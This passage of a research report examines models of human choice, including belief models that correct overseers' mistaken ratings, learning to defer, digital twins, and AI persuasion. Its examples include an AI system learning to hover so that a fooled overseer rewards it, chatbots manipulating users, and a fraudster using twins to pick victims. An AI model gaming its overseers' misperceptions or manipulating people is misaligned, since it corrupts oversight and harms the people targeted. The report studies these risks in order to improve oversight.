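The list $\epsilon(o)$ gives the feature strengths she believes are present. Her values $R$ are the same in both equations, so developers who know $\epsilon$ can collect her ratings, solve the second equation for $R$, and substitute the result into the first.

Suppose there are two features, holding the ball and hovering in front of it without holding it. The overseer rates three clips:

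| Clip | What happened (hold, hover) | What she believes (hold, hover) | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The hand grasps the ball | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 10 |
| 2. The hand hovers, filmed from the front | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 10 |
| 3. The hand hovers, filmed from the side | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | −2 |

If the developers take the first two ratings at face value, holding and hovering are both worth 10, and the system may learn to hover because it is easier. Even if they include the third clip, the average rating for hovering is 4. With the belief model, clips 1 and 2 both show that holding is worth 10, and clip 3 shows that hovering is worth −2. The developers can therefore correct the rating of clip 2 to its true return, 0 × 10 + 1 × (−2) = −2, even though the overseer still thinks she saw a grasp.

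#### What the ratings leave open

Without the third clip, the developers couldn't tell what hovering is worth. Any value would fit the first two ratings, because she believed there was no hovering in either clip. Lang and Forré call this remaining uncertainty about the true return "ambiguity". A belief model is "complete" if there is none. One condition that guarantees completeness is that, for every behaviour the system could produce, developers can build its true features out of the features the overseer believes she sees:

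$$\lambda(\xi) = \sum_o Z_{\xi o} \, \epsilon(o)$$

The numbers $Z_{\xi o}$ are weights. In the example, the true features of clip 2 are (0, 1), which are the features she believes clip 3 has. She can therefore misjudge many clips, as long as she recognises each kind of problem often enough for the ratings to show how much it matters to her.

Lang and Forré give a similar example with computer code. If a reviewer never notices a security vulnerability, her ratings are consistent with her liking vulnerabilities. Adding one piece of code in which she does notice a vulnerability removes the ambiguity, even though she still misses the one in the other piece. Prior knowledge can also help. In another example, four ratings are enough to work out what a child likes in stories, or three if the developers already know that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree.

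Nobody knows an overseer's beliefs exactly, or even every feature she cares about, so Lang and Forré introduce "covering" models. A belief model covers the true one if it can reproduce her ratings and the true returns for any values she might have, even if it uses different features from hers. If it is also complete, developers can use it in place of the true model and still get the right returns. But a covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, and often more, so developers may need more varied ratings.

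Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from a large AI model. The large model's internal activity would supply $\lambda$ when it processes the full record of what happened. To get $\epsilon$, developers could give the same model only what the overseer saw, tell it to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier and less capable version of it. Developers would then fit $R$ to the ratings using $\epsilon$ and apply $R$ to $\lambda$. As some evidence that this could work, they cite Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, because its internal activity can predict people's brain activity during the same tasks.

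#### Mistaken beliefs or unusual tastes

The main problem is that developers can't tell from ratings alone whether the overseer has a mistaken belief or an unusual preference. Someone who gives clip 2 a 10 may think the hand is holding the ball, or may only care where the hand is. If the developers wrongly assume she was fooled, they will override what she wants. Lang and Forré say constructing $\epsilon$ is their "most precarious assumption".

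They can reply that a covering model doesn't have to copy the overseer's beliefs exactly. A rough belief model may also be better than none. Suppose the overseer is only 60% convinced by clip 2, so she believes (0.6, 0.4) and rates it 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−2) = 5.2. Developers who still assume she was completely fooled would estimate holding at 7.6, the average of 10 and 5.2, and hovering at −2. The estimate for holding is too low, but the system still learns to grasp. If the developers took the ratings at face value, they would estimate hovering at 1.6, which would reward it. Developers could also ask overseers what they think happened, not just how much they liked it.

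This reply is still mostly a research plan, because the work is purely theoretical. Lang and Forré assume that the overseer gives exact scores, but raters usually choose between two outputs. The guarantees carry over to such choices only under extra conditions. Lang and Forré also have no general result yet on how much harm an inaccurate belief model does. They suggest starting with tests on synthetic humans whose features and beliefs the researchers know.

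### Directing scrutiny

Developers can also leave the ratings as they are and use a model to choose which ones to check again. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are flawed. A reviewer approves all 900 sound outputs and 30 of the flawed ones, or 930 in total. Her employer can pay for a second review of 100 approved outputs by someone who never makes mistakes.

If the employer picks the 100 at random, the second review will find about 3 of the 30 misses, since 100 × 30 / 930 is 3.2. If a predictor ranks the approved outputs and half of the misses are in its top 100, the second review will find 15. Finding that many with random picks would take about 465 reviews.

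Real reviewers miss more errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct outputs. A second reviewer with the same accuracy would catch about 7 of the 15 missed errors in the top 100 and wrongly reject 8 or 9 of the 85 sound outputs. If the outputs were picked at random instead, she would catch only 1 or 2 missed errors.

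This use of a choice model has a big advantage over steering people, because the employer doesn't have to change the first reviewer's mind and so doesn't need to estimate a treatment effect. A wrong prediction also does fairly little harm, since it usually wastes one review.

The predictor has to combine two estimates:

$$P(\text{miss}) = P(\text{flawed}) \times P(\text{she approves} \mid \text{flawed})$$

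Suppose a change to a payment system has a 20% chance of being flawed, but the reviewer knows the system well and would catch 95% of flaws. The chance that she misses a flaw is 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%. A routine settings change has only a 5% chance of being flawed, but she skims such changes and would catch just 20% of flaws, so the chance of a miss is 4%. With a model of this reviewer, a program would correctly send the settings change to a second reviewer, rather than the payment change it would send if it only looked for bad code.

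Some existing tools use only the first estimate. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) describes a method for correcting two datasets of sentences translated into formal logic. An AI checker sorts the translations, and people start with the ones it can't process or is unsure about and end with the ones it considers correct. Accuracy rises fastest at the beginning of the review, but the method has no model of the person who made the mistake.

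#### Learning to defer

Research on learning to defer addresses the closely related problem of when a program should answer by itself and when it should hand the case to a human. An older method hands over cases whenever the program is unsure, regardless of who receives them. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) introduced programs that adapt to the strengths and biases of the person who takes over. When that person was highly accurate, such a program combined accuracy and fairness better than the older method did.

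Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best rule for the case in which all mistakes are equally bad. The program should defer if

$$P(M = Y \mid x) \ge \max_y P(Y = y \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the case, $Y$ is the right answer and $M$ is the human's answer. In other words, it should defer if the human is at least as likely to be right as the program's best guess. If a program is 80% sure that an X-ray shows pneumonia, and the radiologist is right about 90% of X-rays like this one, the radiologist should decide.

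To teach a program this rule, Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to its list of possible answers. Softmax gives each answer a probability $p$, and training reduces the penalty

$$L = -\log p(Y \mid x) - \mathbb{1}[M = Y] \, \log p(\text{defer} \mid x)$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[M = Y]$ is 1 if the human was right about the case and 0 otherwise, so the program learns to defer on the kinds of cases this person gets right. For the X-ray, an ideally trained program would give pneumonia a probability of 0.42, no pneumonia 0.11 and deferring 0.47, so it would hand the case to the human. Training both parts together also lets a program with limited capacity focus on cases the human tends to get wrong.

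Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes this kind of delegation among its methods for overseeing AI systems. Jain and colleagues, most of them also at Google DeepMind, tested a simple version on the Gemini sentences. They built an AI rater that searches the web, ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often the runs agreed. For the 280 of 1,918 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, people decided by majority vote.

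On those 280 sentences, the AI rater was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. On the whole set, the AI rater alone was already more accurate than people, at 87.7%. The combination raised accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when people also saw the web pages and quotes that the AI rater had found. These modest gains may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold after comparing thresholds on the same sentences.

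However, the experiment doesn't show that choice models improve oversight. The program selected which sentences to hand over by estimating its own accuracy, and it had no model of any particular rater. A model of individual raters could improve on this by predicting which rater should get a sentence, or which sentences people are likely to get wrong too.

#### Where the right answers come from

A predictor of mistakes needs examples of mistakes to learn from. The analysis in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), a theoretical paper on deferral, assumes training cases with known right answers and recorded human decisions. But oversight is most important where right answers are hard to get. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that on vague research tasks "human approval does not indicate correctness", and that systematic errors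 can go unnoticed. If nobody discovers that an approved output was flawed, the predictor will learn that approving it was correct.

Developers can create some of these examples themselves by planting flaws, as the EduPanel researchers did, so that they know every right answer in advance. This takes much less work than carefully reviewing a random sample of approved outputs. In the example with 930 approved outputs, collecting 100 known misses that way would take about 3,100 reviews. Planting flaws is a good answer for ordinary code and factual claims, but a much weaker one for research that no human can evaluate, because people can only plant flaws that they understand, and a predictor trained on those may miss the others.

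People's accuracy also changes over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who read breast X-rays. The share of healthy cases they correctly identified fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, the accuracy of individual ratings had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and showing them the AI rater's evidence no longer helped. A model fitted to last month's decisions may therefore send the wrong cases to the second reviewer.

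Mou and colleagues address this by giving the program a running record of whether the person's recent answers were right. This worked better than ordinary learning to defer in their tests on everyday images, chest X-rays and hate speech. The experts were all simulated, although for the everyday images their accuracy rose and fell as real annotators' accuracy does. The method also needs someone to check at least some of the person's recent answers. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) lists other work on missing human answers and on people the program has never seen. So changes in people seem easier to handle than tasks on which nobody knows the right answer.

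### Trying things out on simulated people

Companies could also use choice models to test review procedures and AI products on simulated people before real people encounter them. For some products, this may be the only ethical way to start. For example, a company can have thousands of simulated users describe a mental-health crisis to a new chatbot and examine its answers, whereas it would be unethical to recruit people in crisis to find out whether the chatbot makes them worse.

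A company could improve its review procedures by reversing the goal of the adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained. That program searched for an order of shapes that increased people's errors. The same method could search for the order of a review queue that leads to the fewest errors, or for the number of planted flaws that keeps a reviewer alert. AISI wants to find remedies for this problem of monotonous work, and simulated reviewers could narrow the options before a trial with real ones.

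Even a crude model of a reviewer can be informative. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on payments by the main US food-aid programme. It represents the human reviewer by a single number, the probability of correcting an error that AI has flagged. The study compares a procedure in which people review only the cases AI flags with one that also includes ordinary reviews.

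If the AI flags 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reach the target with the AI-only procedure and 25 with the combined one. If it flags all of them, the numbers are 21 and 27. The combined procedure depends less on the AI because ordinary reviews can find errors the AI missed. This is useful to know before paying for a real trial, but the simulation can't show whether reviewers would become careless once they expect the AI to catch everything.

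A language model can play a more realistic reviewer because it can decide how much to check. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed AI-written summaries of company accounts, and the experimenter set the error rate and told the model what it was. In almost every review, the model checked either nothing or everything. The average amount of checking rose gradually with the error rate, so a manager who looked only at averages would have wrongly concluded that the model checked a little more in each review as errors became more common.

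It is unknown whether people behave like this. According to the paper, the test "says nothing directly about people", which is also the main objection to testing on simulated people in general. A language model doesn't get tired at the end of a shift or worry about annoying a colleague, so a procedure that works well on simulated reviewers may fail on real ones. Irving and Askell recommended the opposite substitution, with real people playing the AI systems, because they thought only studying humans could resolve the uncertainty about human behaviour.

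The best reply is that companies can use simulations to choose what to test on people, rather than to replace those tests. Suppose a company has 20 ideas for a better review procedure but can try only three on real reviewers. Picking three at random gives it a 15% chance of including the best one. If a simulation raises that chance to 40%, it is probably worth running, even if its predicted error rates are all wrong.

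This reply works less well for safety tests of products. If a chatbot manipulates simulated users, the company has good reason to fix it or investigate further, and a false alarm wastes only some time. But a chatbot that passes the test may still manipulate real people who have weaknesses that the simulated users lack. How often that happens depends on how closely the simulated users resemble real ones. When a company releases a product just because it passed such a test, its customers are the first real people the product is tested on.

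## The view that the models are too weak for either use

People who fear manipulation and people who hope for better oversight both assume that a choice model can tell one person from another, but sceptics doubt that it can do this well enough to matter. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) compared 1,784 people with their digital twins and concluded that companies relying on twins may be acting on "an illusion of personalization rather than genuine individual-level insight".

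Sceptics can accept that AI persuades people and helps reviewers, but they doubt that predicting individuals adds much to either. If they are right, a rail company with a detailed model of Maria is barely more able to steer her than one that knows only her age and income. Similarly, an employer may know that reviewers miss more flaws late in a shift without knowing whether a particular reviewer will miss a particular flaw.

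### How to read an accuracy score

Suppose a company says its model predicts people's answers correctly half the time. On yes-or-no questions, that is no better than guessing at random. On questions with five possible answers, it is much better than random guessing, which is right 20% of the time, but only slightly better than always answering "agree" if 45% of people choose that answer.

A fairer measure is how much of the gap between a simple baseline and perfection the model closes:

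$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

An accuracy of 0.50 gives a skill of 0.30 / 0.80, or 0.38, compared with random guessing among five options, but only 0.05 / 0.55, or 0.09, compared with always saying "agree".

Some studies give partial credit for near misses. Peng and colleagues divide the distance between the person's answer and the twin's by the range of the scale, and subtract the result from 1. If Maria answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Even guesses that use no information about the person can score high on this measure. If people spread their answers evenly over the seven points, the average score is 0.62 for random answers and 0.71 for a program that always answers 4.

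Accuracy also doesn't show whether a model can rank people. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate how little control they feel they have, one at 2 and the other at 4. Twins built only from demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins built from more data might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is off by one point, so both pairs are equally accurate, but only the second pair gets the order right. Correlation measures how closely the twins' answers rise and fall with people's. It is 1 if they do so exactly and 0 if there is no such relationship. The order may be all that matters to a seller deciding whom to call first or an employer deciding which review to check first.

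### Centaur and its critics

Centaur, a language model that Binz and colleagues trained on ten million choices from psychology experiments, predicted the choices of participants who were not in its training data better than existing cognitive models did. It also generalized to new cover stories, changes to the structure of a task and entirely new domains. The cognitive models are a serious baseline because psychologists had tailored many of them to a particular kind of task.

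However, Centaur could achieve this without capturing much about individuals. Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cross-Centaur* that its training data never follow the same person from one experiment to another. Centaur can use a person's first 50 plays on a slot machine to predict the next one, but it was not trained to use those plays to predict how that person would share money with a stranger.

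Ye and colleagues, who built Chiron, object that models like Centaur have no explicit measure of a person's traits and can learn shortcuts that work only on particular tasks. Peng and colleagues tried to build digital twins on top of Centaur and got worse results than with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They caution that the cause may be the Meta model underneath Centaur or the way they formatted the questions. Their survey questions were also very different from the laboratory games that Centaur learned from, so their result is weak evidence against Centaur as a model of those games.

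#### What a person's own record adds

Asano and colleagues collected the data that Centaur lacked. They had 601 people in the United States complete several kinds of task, and 591 of them agreed to have their decisions released, 261,551 in total. The 12 tasks fall into four groups: slot machines with unknown odds, trade-offs between risk, reward and delay, judgements about categories and quantities, and social games about sharing and cooperation. The team trained a language model, Cross-Centaur, to predict what someone would do in one task from what they did in another.

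The most informative test replaced the person's record with a stranger's, or left it out. If the model uses what it knows about the individual, both changes should hurt. Asano and colleagues score predictions with the penalty −log P, the same one that developers use to train reward models. The table converts their average penalties back into the typical probability that the model gave to what the person actually did. (Strictly, the probability applies to each piece of text in the answer.)

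| Kind of task | With the person's own record | With a stranger's record | With no record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machines | 46.1% | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| Risk, reward and delay | 45.4% | 42.4% | 41.1% |
| Categories and quantities | 45.8% | 45.6% | 44.8% |
| Sharing and cooperation | 34.5% | 32.7% | 32.5% |

The person's own record helps in all four groups, but it adds at most three percentage points over a stranger's. Sceptics can fairly call this tiny. However, whichever record the model starts with, it is also given each choice the person has already made in the new task. It may therefore have learned a lot about the person by the tenth choice, and the table measures only what the record from the other task adds.

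Whether behavior in one part of a person's life predicts behavior in another still matters to a company that has observed only the first. How a person plays slot machines seems to reveal very little about what they will do elsewhere.

### Chiron

Chiron learned to measure people's traits as well as to predict the answers of individuals and groups. It first reads everything available about a person, such as questionnaire answers or tweets. At the end of this text, the network's internal state is a long list of numbers. Ye and colleagues scale the list to a standard length and subtract the average over many people, which leaves a list $d$ of how this person differs from the average. The score for a trait $c$, such as conscientiousness, is

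$$s_c = a_c \cos(d, v_c) + b_c$$

Here $v_c$ is a direction that the network has learned to associate with the trait. The cosine is 1 if $d$ points the same way, 0 if it is at right angles and −1 if it points the opposite way. The numbers $a_c$ and $b_c$ set the scale. Chiron does this for 109 traits, and training reduces a combined penalty:

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + 8 \, L_{\text{traits}} + L_{\text{population}}$$

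All three parts adjust the same network, so learning to measure conscientiousness can help it predict who keeps a tidy desk. In one demonstration, Ye and colleagues described an invented person with three disorganised habits and replaced them one at a time with organised ones. Chiron's predicted rating of a clerical task, maintaining employee records, rose from 2.3 to 2.9, 3.6 and 4.4 on a five-point scale. The original language model's prediction stayed between 1.1 and 1.3 for the first three descriptions, then jumped to 5.0. Chiron's answers look more sensible, but nobody can check them because the person doesn't exist.

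#### What an accuracy of 0.504 means

Ye and colleagues tested Chiron on real people's answers in 4,767 cases across 29 domains, mostly personality and attitude questionnaires. They hid some of each person's answers and counted how many Chiron predicted exactly right. Four of the domains were not in its prediction training.

| | Chiron | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
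| All 29 domains | 0.504 | 0.418 | 0.402 | 0.393 |
| 25 domains used in training | 0.522 | 0.425 | 0.409 | 0.406 |
| 4 new domains | 0.391 | 0.370 | 0.352 | 0.312 |

The number of options varies between domains, so 0.504 can't be compared with a single chance level. A narcissism questionnaire asks people to choose between two statements, so random guessing would score 0.50. Chiron scored 0.755 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.747. A questionnaire about job interests has five options, so guessing would score 0.20. Chiron scored 0.464 and GPT-6 Sol scored 0.456. All of these scores are well above chance, but a program that always gives the most common answer would also beat random guessing.

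Chiron's largest leads come from domains that have little to do with choices. In one, the model has to reproduce a label about self-esteem attached to a Reddit post. Chiron was right 88% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 28%, probably in part because Chiron had learned from other examples how the dataset uses its labels. In another, the model has to name the mental-health condition that a dataset lists for a Twitter user. A third uses questions that an AI system wrote about people's blogs, and Chiron may have learned in training how that system phrases its correct answers. Without these three domains, Chiron's lead over GPT-6 Sol shrinks from 8.6 percentage points to about 6.

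Ye and colleagues also turned off the general models' reasoning, which may have lowered their scores. Even so, general ability seems to help surprisingly little. GPT-6 Sol scored less than four points higher than the small open model that Ye and colleagues used to build Chiron.

Chiron's most impressive results concern groups. It correctly predicted the direction of 90.5% of 42 effects in psychology and management experiments, compared with 79% to 83% for the general models. It also estimated the size of effects much more accurately. General models exaggerate effects because their simulated participants are too alike, and researchers usually measure an effect relative to how much people differ. But an average effect doesn't show which individuals a message would influence.

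### Digital twins

The best-known evidence in favour of twins comes from the Stanford team led by Joon Sung Park, whose research became the basis of Simile. According to Peng and colleagues, the team's twins reached an accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. This figure takes into account that people don't always give the same answer twice:

$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{share of the person's answers that the twin matches}}{\text{share that the person repeats when asked again}}$$

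Suppose someone repeats 80% of her answers when asked the same questions again, and her twin matches 68% of her answers. The twin's normalised accuracy is 0.68 / 0.80, or 0.85. Dividing makes sense because a twin can't be expected to predict answers that the person herself changes. But it also raises the score of a crude rule. A program that always gives the most common answer and is right 55% of the time would score 0.69.

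Peng and colleagues object that the interviews are not public, so nobody outside Park's team can check how closely they overlap with the survey. If someone talked for ten minutes about her religion, her twin could answer questions about church without inferring much. They also point out that Park's team calculated correlations across questions for each person. Nearly everyone prefers holidays to dental appointments, so a twin that gives average answers would correlate well with any one person's answers without capturing how that person differs from others.

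#### The largest public test

Peng and colleagues built their twins from a public dataset in which people answered more than 500 questions about their personality, finances, thinking and background. In an earlier test on this dataset, the twins had a reported accuracy of 72%, or 88% after normalising, but the test included no comparison with simpler models. Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies and gave the twins the same questions. The 164 outcomes included how willing people were to share an article and how likely they were to apply for a job.

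| What the language model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, without a language model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The difference in accuracy between full twins and twins with only demographic facts is small enough to be chance. Compared with a model that knew nothing about the person, the full twins closed only about 5% of the gap to a perfect score. A correlation of 0.197 means that the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation between people. (The model that knew nothing has a correlation above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.)

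GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are newer than GPT-4.1, did not do better overall, and the best correlation that Peng and colleagues got from any version was 0.232. They also gave the same personal data to XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, and trained it on other people's answers to the question it had to predict. Even with 650 people in the training data, its correlation stayed below 0.29. This suggests that much of the problem lies in the data. Five hundred answers about someone's personality and finances don't contain much information about whether she will share a particular article.

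The twins look better in one respect, because they were given no answers to the new questions, while XGBoost needed about 180 people's answers to match their correlation. A company that wants a rough ranking before it has collected any data may find the twins useful.

Gupta's Science News report of September 2026 is probably about this same study, so counting the two as independent evidence would be a mistake. The report describes the same finding, and two weeks later InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026) gave identical figures and said the Columbia University study had appeared in *Science Advances*.

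#### When interviews help

Digital twins did better in a smaller study. HugAgent, a test by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, interviewed 54 people about topics such as universal healthcare and public surveillance, then asked language models how each person would answer in new situations. According to Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), giving GPT-4o the person's interview raised its accuracy from 39.8% to 63.1%. The best model reached 68.6%. Participants gave the same answer two weeks later 85.7% of the time, so the best model's accuracy was about 80% of that rate.

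The personal data probably helped so much more here because the interviews covered the same topics as the questions. But adding more of this data didn't reliably help. One model's accuracy fell from 61.8% to 59.0% as it received more rounds of the interview.

HugAgent also tested whether a model can predict that someone will change their mind, which matters directly for persuasion. On healthcare, when GPT-4o predicted a change, it got the direction right 88.9% of the time. But it was right about whether the person would change at all only 49.4% of the time. A campaigner using this model would know which way people might move but not whom to spend time on.

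### Five ways in which twins distort people

Peng and colleagues describe five patterns in the twins' errors. The first is that the twins are too similar to each other. Their answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average were closer to the answers of a model with no personal data than to those of the people the twins were meant to copy.

The second is stereotyping. The full twins' answers were closer still to those of twins that knew only demographic facts. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found a related problem in surveys of simulated people, who tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. A seller who relies on twins may therefore believe he is using Maria's personality when he is mostly using her age, income and politics.

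Twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. This could protect poorer people from precise targeting, but it would also make an oversight tool less reliable for reviewers from groups that twins predict less accurately, for example by sending the wrong cases to be checked.

A fourth distortion is ideological. The twins' answers expressed trust in others more often than the people's answers did, and they showed more acceptance of hiring by algorithm and less concern about targeted advertising. An advertiser who used the twins to test whether a campaign was too intrusive would get an overly reassuring answer.

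The last distortion, which Peng and colleagues call hyper-rationality, is the most serious for both uses. Twins' answers reflected facts that their human counterparts didn't know and contained fewer errors of judgement. They showed a strong default effect (sticking with whatever option is preselected) in a famous experiment that was probably in their training data, but not in a newly designed one. Both uses require a model that reproduces a person's weaknesses, whether the aim is to exploit them or to predict which bugs a reviewer will miss.

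The twins' correlation with people was higher than average on outcomes about cognitive skills, so they may make everyone look too careful but still rank people partly correctly by how careful they are. An employer could correct for this by taking the ranking from the twins and the actual error rate from a sample of real reviews.

### Learning about people from conversation

Chatbots may be able to learn about people without asking them to answer 500 questions. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) brings together dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants. Some tested whether models can infer hidden facts about people from conversation and predict their goals, and the institute reports that models can infer such facts.

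This weakens the sceptics' case if the models perform poorly because they lack relevant information. A chatbot can ask about the decision someone is facing, which the questionnaires in Peng's study couldn't. But inferring a fact about someone is easier than predicting what she will do. The full twins already had their counterparts' income, politics and personality scores, and this hardly improved their accuracy. If a chatbot infers that Maria is worried about money, it still has to predict whether the worry will make her buy an annual pass, to save in the long run, or avoid it, to save this month.

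A good score for inferring hidden facts also needs to be compared with a baseline, because many of these facts are easy to guess from someone's age or the topic of the conversation. A model that relies on such cues has learned little about the individual.

### What a small edge is worth

The best reply to the sceptics is that a model can be wrong about most individuals and still be useful to someone who deals with very many of them.

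Suppose a fraudster has a million phone numbers and time for 100,000 calls, and his trick would work on 5% of people. He uses twins to pick the people who seem most likely to fall for it. Nobody sends him money without a call, so the treatment effect of a call is the probability that the person called pays. Assume that the twins' estimates correlate with people's real susceptibility as weakly as the twins' answers correlated with people's real answers in Peng's study, and that both the estimates and the susceptibility follow bell curves.

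| How he picks 100,000 people | Correlation | Victims |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 5,000 |
| Twins with 14 demographic facts | 0.145 | 8,000 |
| Full twins | 0.197 | 9,300 |
| Perfect knowledge | 1 | 50,000 |

When a fraudster uses full twins to choose whom to call, more than nine out of ten people he calls still don't pay. But he finds 4,300 more victims than he would by calling people at random. Sceptics can point out that demographic facts alone account for 3,000 of these. The detailed personal data adds the other 1,300, a modest gain for the fraudster that does terrible harm to those people.

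The same numbers apply to an employer with a million approved outputs, 5% of which contain a flaw that the reviewer missed, and a budget for 100,000 second reviews. Compared with choosing outputs at random, a predictor with a correlation of 0.197 would nearly double the number of flawed outputs among those reviewed, from 5,000 to 9,300, but 40,700 would remain. The fraudster profits from every victim and can ignore everyone else, whereas the employer may face a disaster if just one of the remaining flaws is serious enough. So a weak model may be more useful to an attacker than to a defender, at least where a single mistake can be catastrophic, though with ordinary bugs the defender benefits from each one caught.

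The earlier example of 930 approved outputs with 30 missed flaws assumed that a predictor could place half of the missed flaws in its top 100. With a correlation of about 0.2, it would place only about 6 there, compared with 3 at random. Placing 15 there would take a correlation of about 0.55. Peng's twins reached that level on at least one outcome, the feeling of lacking control, but their average was far lower.

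An edge of this size is little use against one particular person. If the model places her in the most susceptible tenth, the chance that the fraudster's trick works on her rises from 5% to 9.3%. Someone who needs one specific engineer's approval would probably do better learning about her some other way.

There is little direct evidence on what such an edge is worth to a business. *A bank tested AI customer twins for marketing* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that a bank got higher response rates for two kinds of offers when it used twins to help personalise its messages. The test involved about 330,000 customers, but it compared the whole new process with the old one, so it doesn't show how much the twins contributed.

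### What specialised training adds

The sceptics' evidence is strongest against general-purpose twins answering questions on unfamiliar topics. Specialised training helps a lot when it covers the kind of choice the model has to predict, and much less otherwise. Chiron outperformed the best general model by almost 10 percentage points in the domains it had trained on and by 2 points in new ones.

Asano and colleagues found something similar when they compared Cross-Centaur with a small version of Centaur that they had trained themselves. When they left a task out of Cross-Centaur's training, it still predicted that task better than Centaur in 9 of 12 cases, but in 7 of those the average penalty fell by less than 0.01. In one of the slot-machine tasks, it also predicted a narrower range of behaviour than people showed, much as Peng's twins were too similar to each other.

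The most useful data is a record of many people making the same kind of choice. A shopping platform has this for purchases, and a software company has it for code reviews. Neither needs to know anyone's views on religion or how they play slot machines. The adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained needed no personal profiles, because its predictor had learned from hundreds of other people doing the same task. A company can therefore steer people who share a weakness, even if its model is poor at telling them apart.

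In oversight, a model of the average reviewer is enough to identify a kind of flaw that all reviewers miss. But if one reviewer misses security problems and another misses faulty arithmetic, the employer needs to predict each reviewer's mistakes to decide who should check what. It can learn to do so from their past decisions, which are much closer to the choice in question than Peng's 500 questions are, but only if someone has found out which of those decisions were wrong.

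## Does knowing the individual make persuasion stronger?

The fraudster in the earlier example used digital twins to choose whom to call, but he told them all the same story. Personalisation would mean changing the story to suit each person. How much this adds depends on how differently people react to the same story.

Suppose there are two equally common types of people. The first type accepts message A with probability 0.5 and message B with probability 0.2. For the second type, these probabilities are reversed. A campaign that sends everyone the same message persuades 35% of them, and one that always sends each person the message their type is more likely to accept persuades 50%. If a model guesses people's types correctly 70% of the time, a campaign that uses its guesses persuades 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 41%.

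Let $q$ be the probability that the model guesses correctly, and $d$ how much better the right message works than the wrong one. In a symmetrical case like this, the gain over a single message is

$$\text{gain} = \left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) d$$

When $q$ is 0.7 and $d$ is 0.3, the gain is 0.06. The gain is zero if the model guesses at random or if everyone responds best to the same message. Suppose the first type accepts either message with probability 0.5 and the second accepts either with probability 0.2. A model that recognises the types would then help the campaign decide whom to contact, but not which message to send.

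Instead of personalising, the campaign could look for a better message for everyone. If message C persuades 42% of both types, using it works better than choosing messages with the model that is right 70% of the time. The campaign could also give everyone both arguments. If people who reject one are no less likely to accept the other, each type accepts at least one with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.8, or 60%, which is better than perfect matching. An advert may have room for only one argument, but a chatbot can easily make both.

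### What personal data adds to a conversation

The largest test of personalised AI persuasion found that personalisation increased persuasion only slightly. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models about political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

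They tried three kinds of personalisation. The simplest put the participant's first rating, and a written explanation of it, into the model's prompt. The second trained the model on conversations that came with this information and nine more facts, such as age, gender and party. In the third, a reward model used all of this to pick the reply that would persuade the participant most. (This reward model predicted changes in belief, not which output a rater would prefer.)

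On average, personal data added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point in any experiment. Other changes to the AI did much more:

| Change | Extra points | Increase in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the AI personal data | 0.4 | 5% |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 | 15% |
| Telling the AI to provide facts and evidence | 2.3 | 27% |
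| Choosing an open model's replies with a reward model | 2.3 | 32% |
| A newer version of GPT-4o with different final training | 3.5 | 41% |

According to the formula, an AI that could tell which of two approaches suited a participant 70% of the time would gain 0.43 points if the better approach worked only about 2 points better than the other. If it could always tell, a difference of under 1 point would be enough. So either people react in much the same way to political arguments, or the personal data didn't show how they differ. Hackenburg and colleagues favour the first explanation. The reward model was trained on tens of thousands of real conversations, so it should have picked up any strong link between the personal data and what persuades people.

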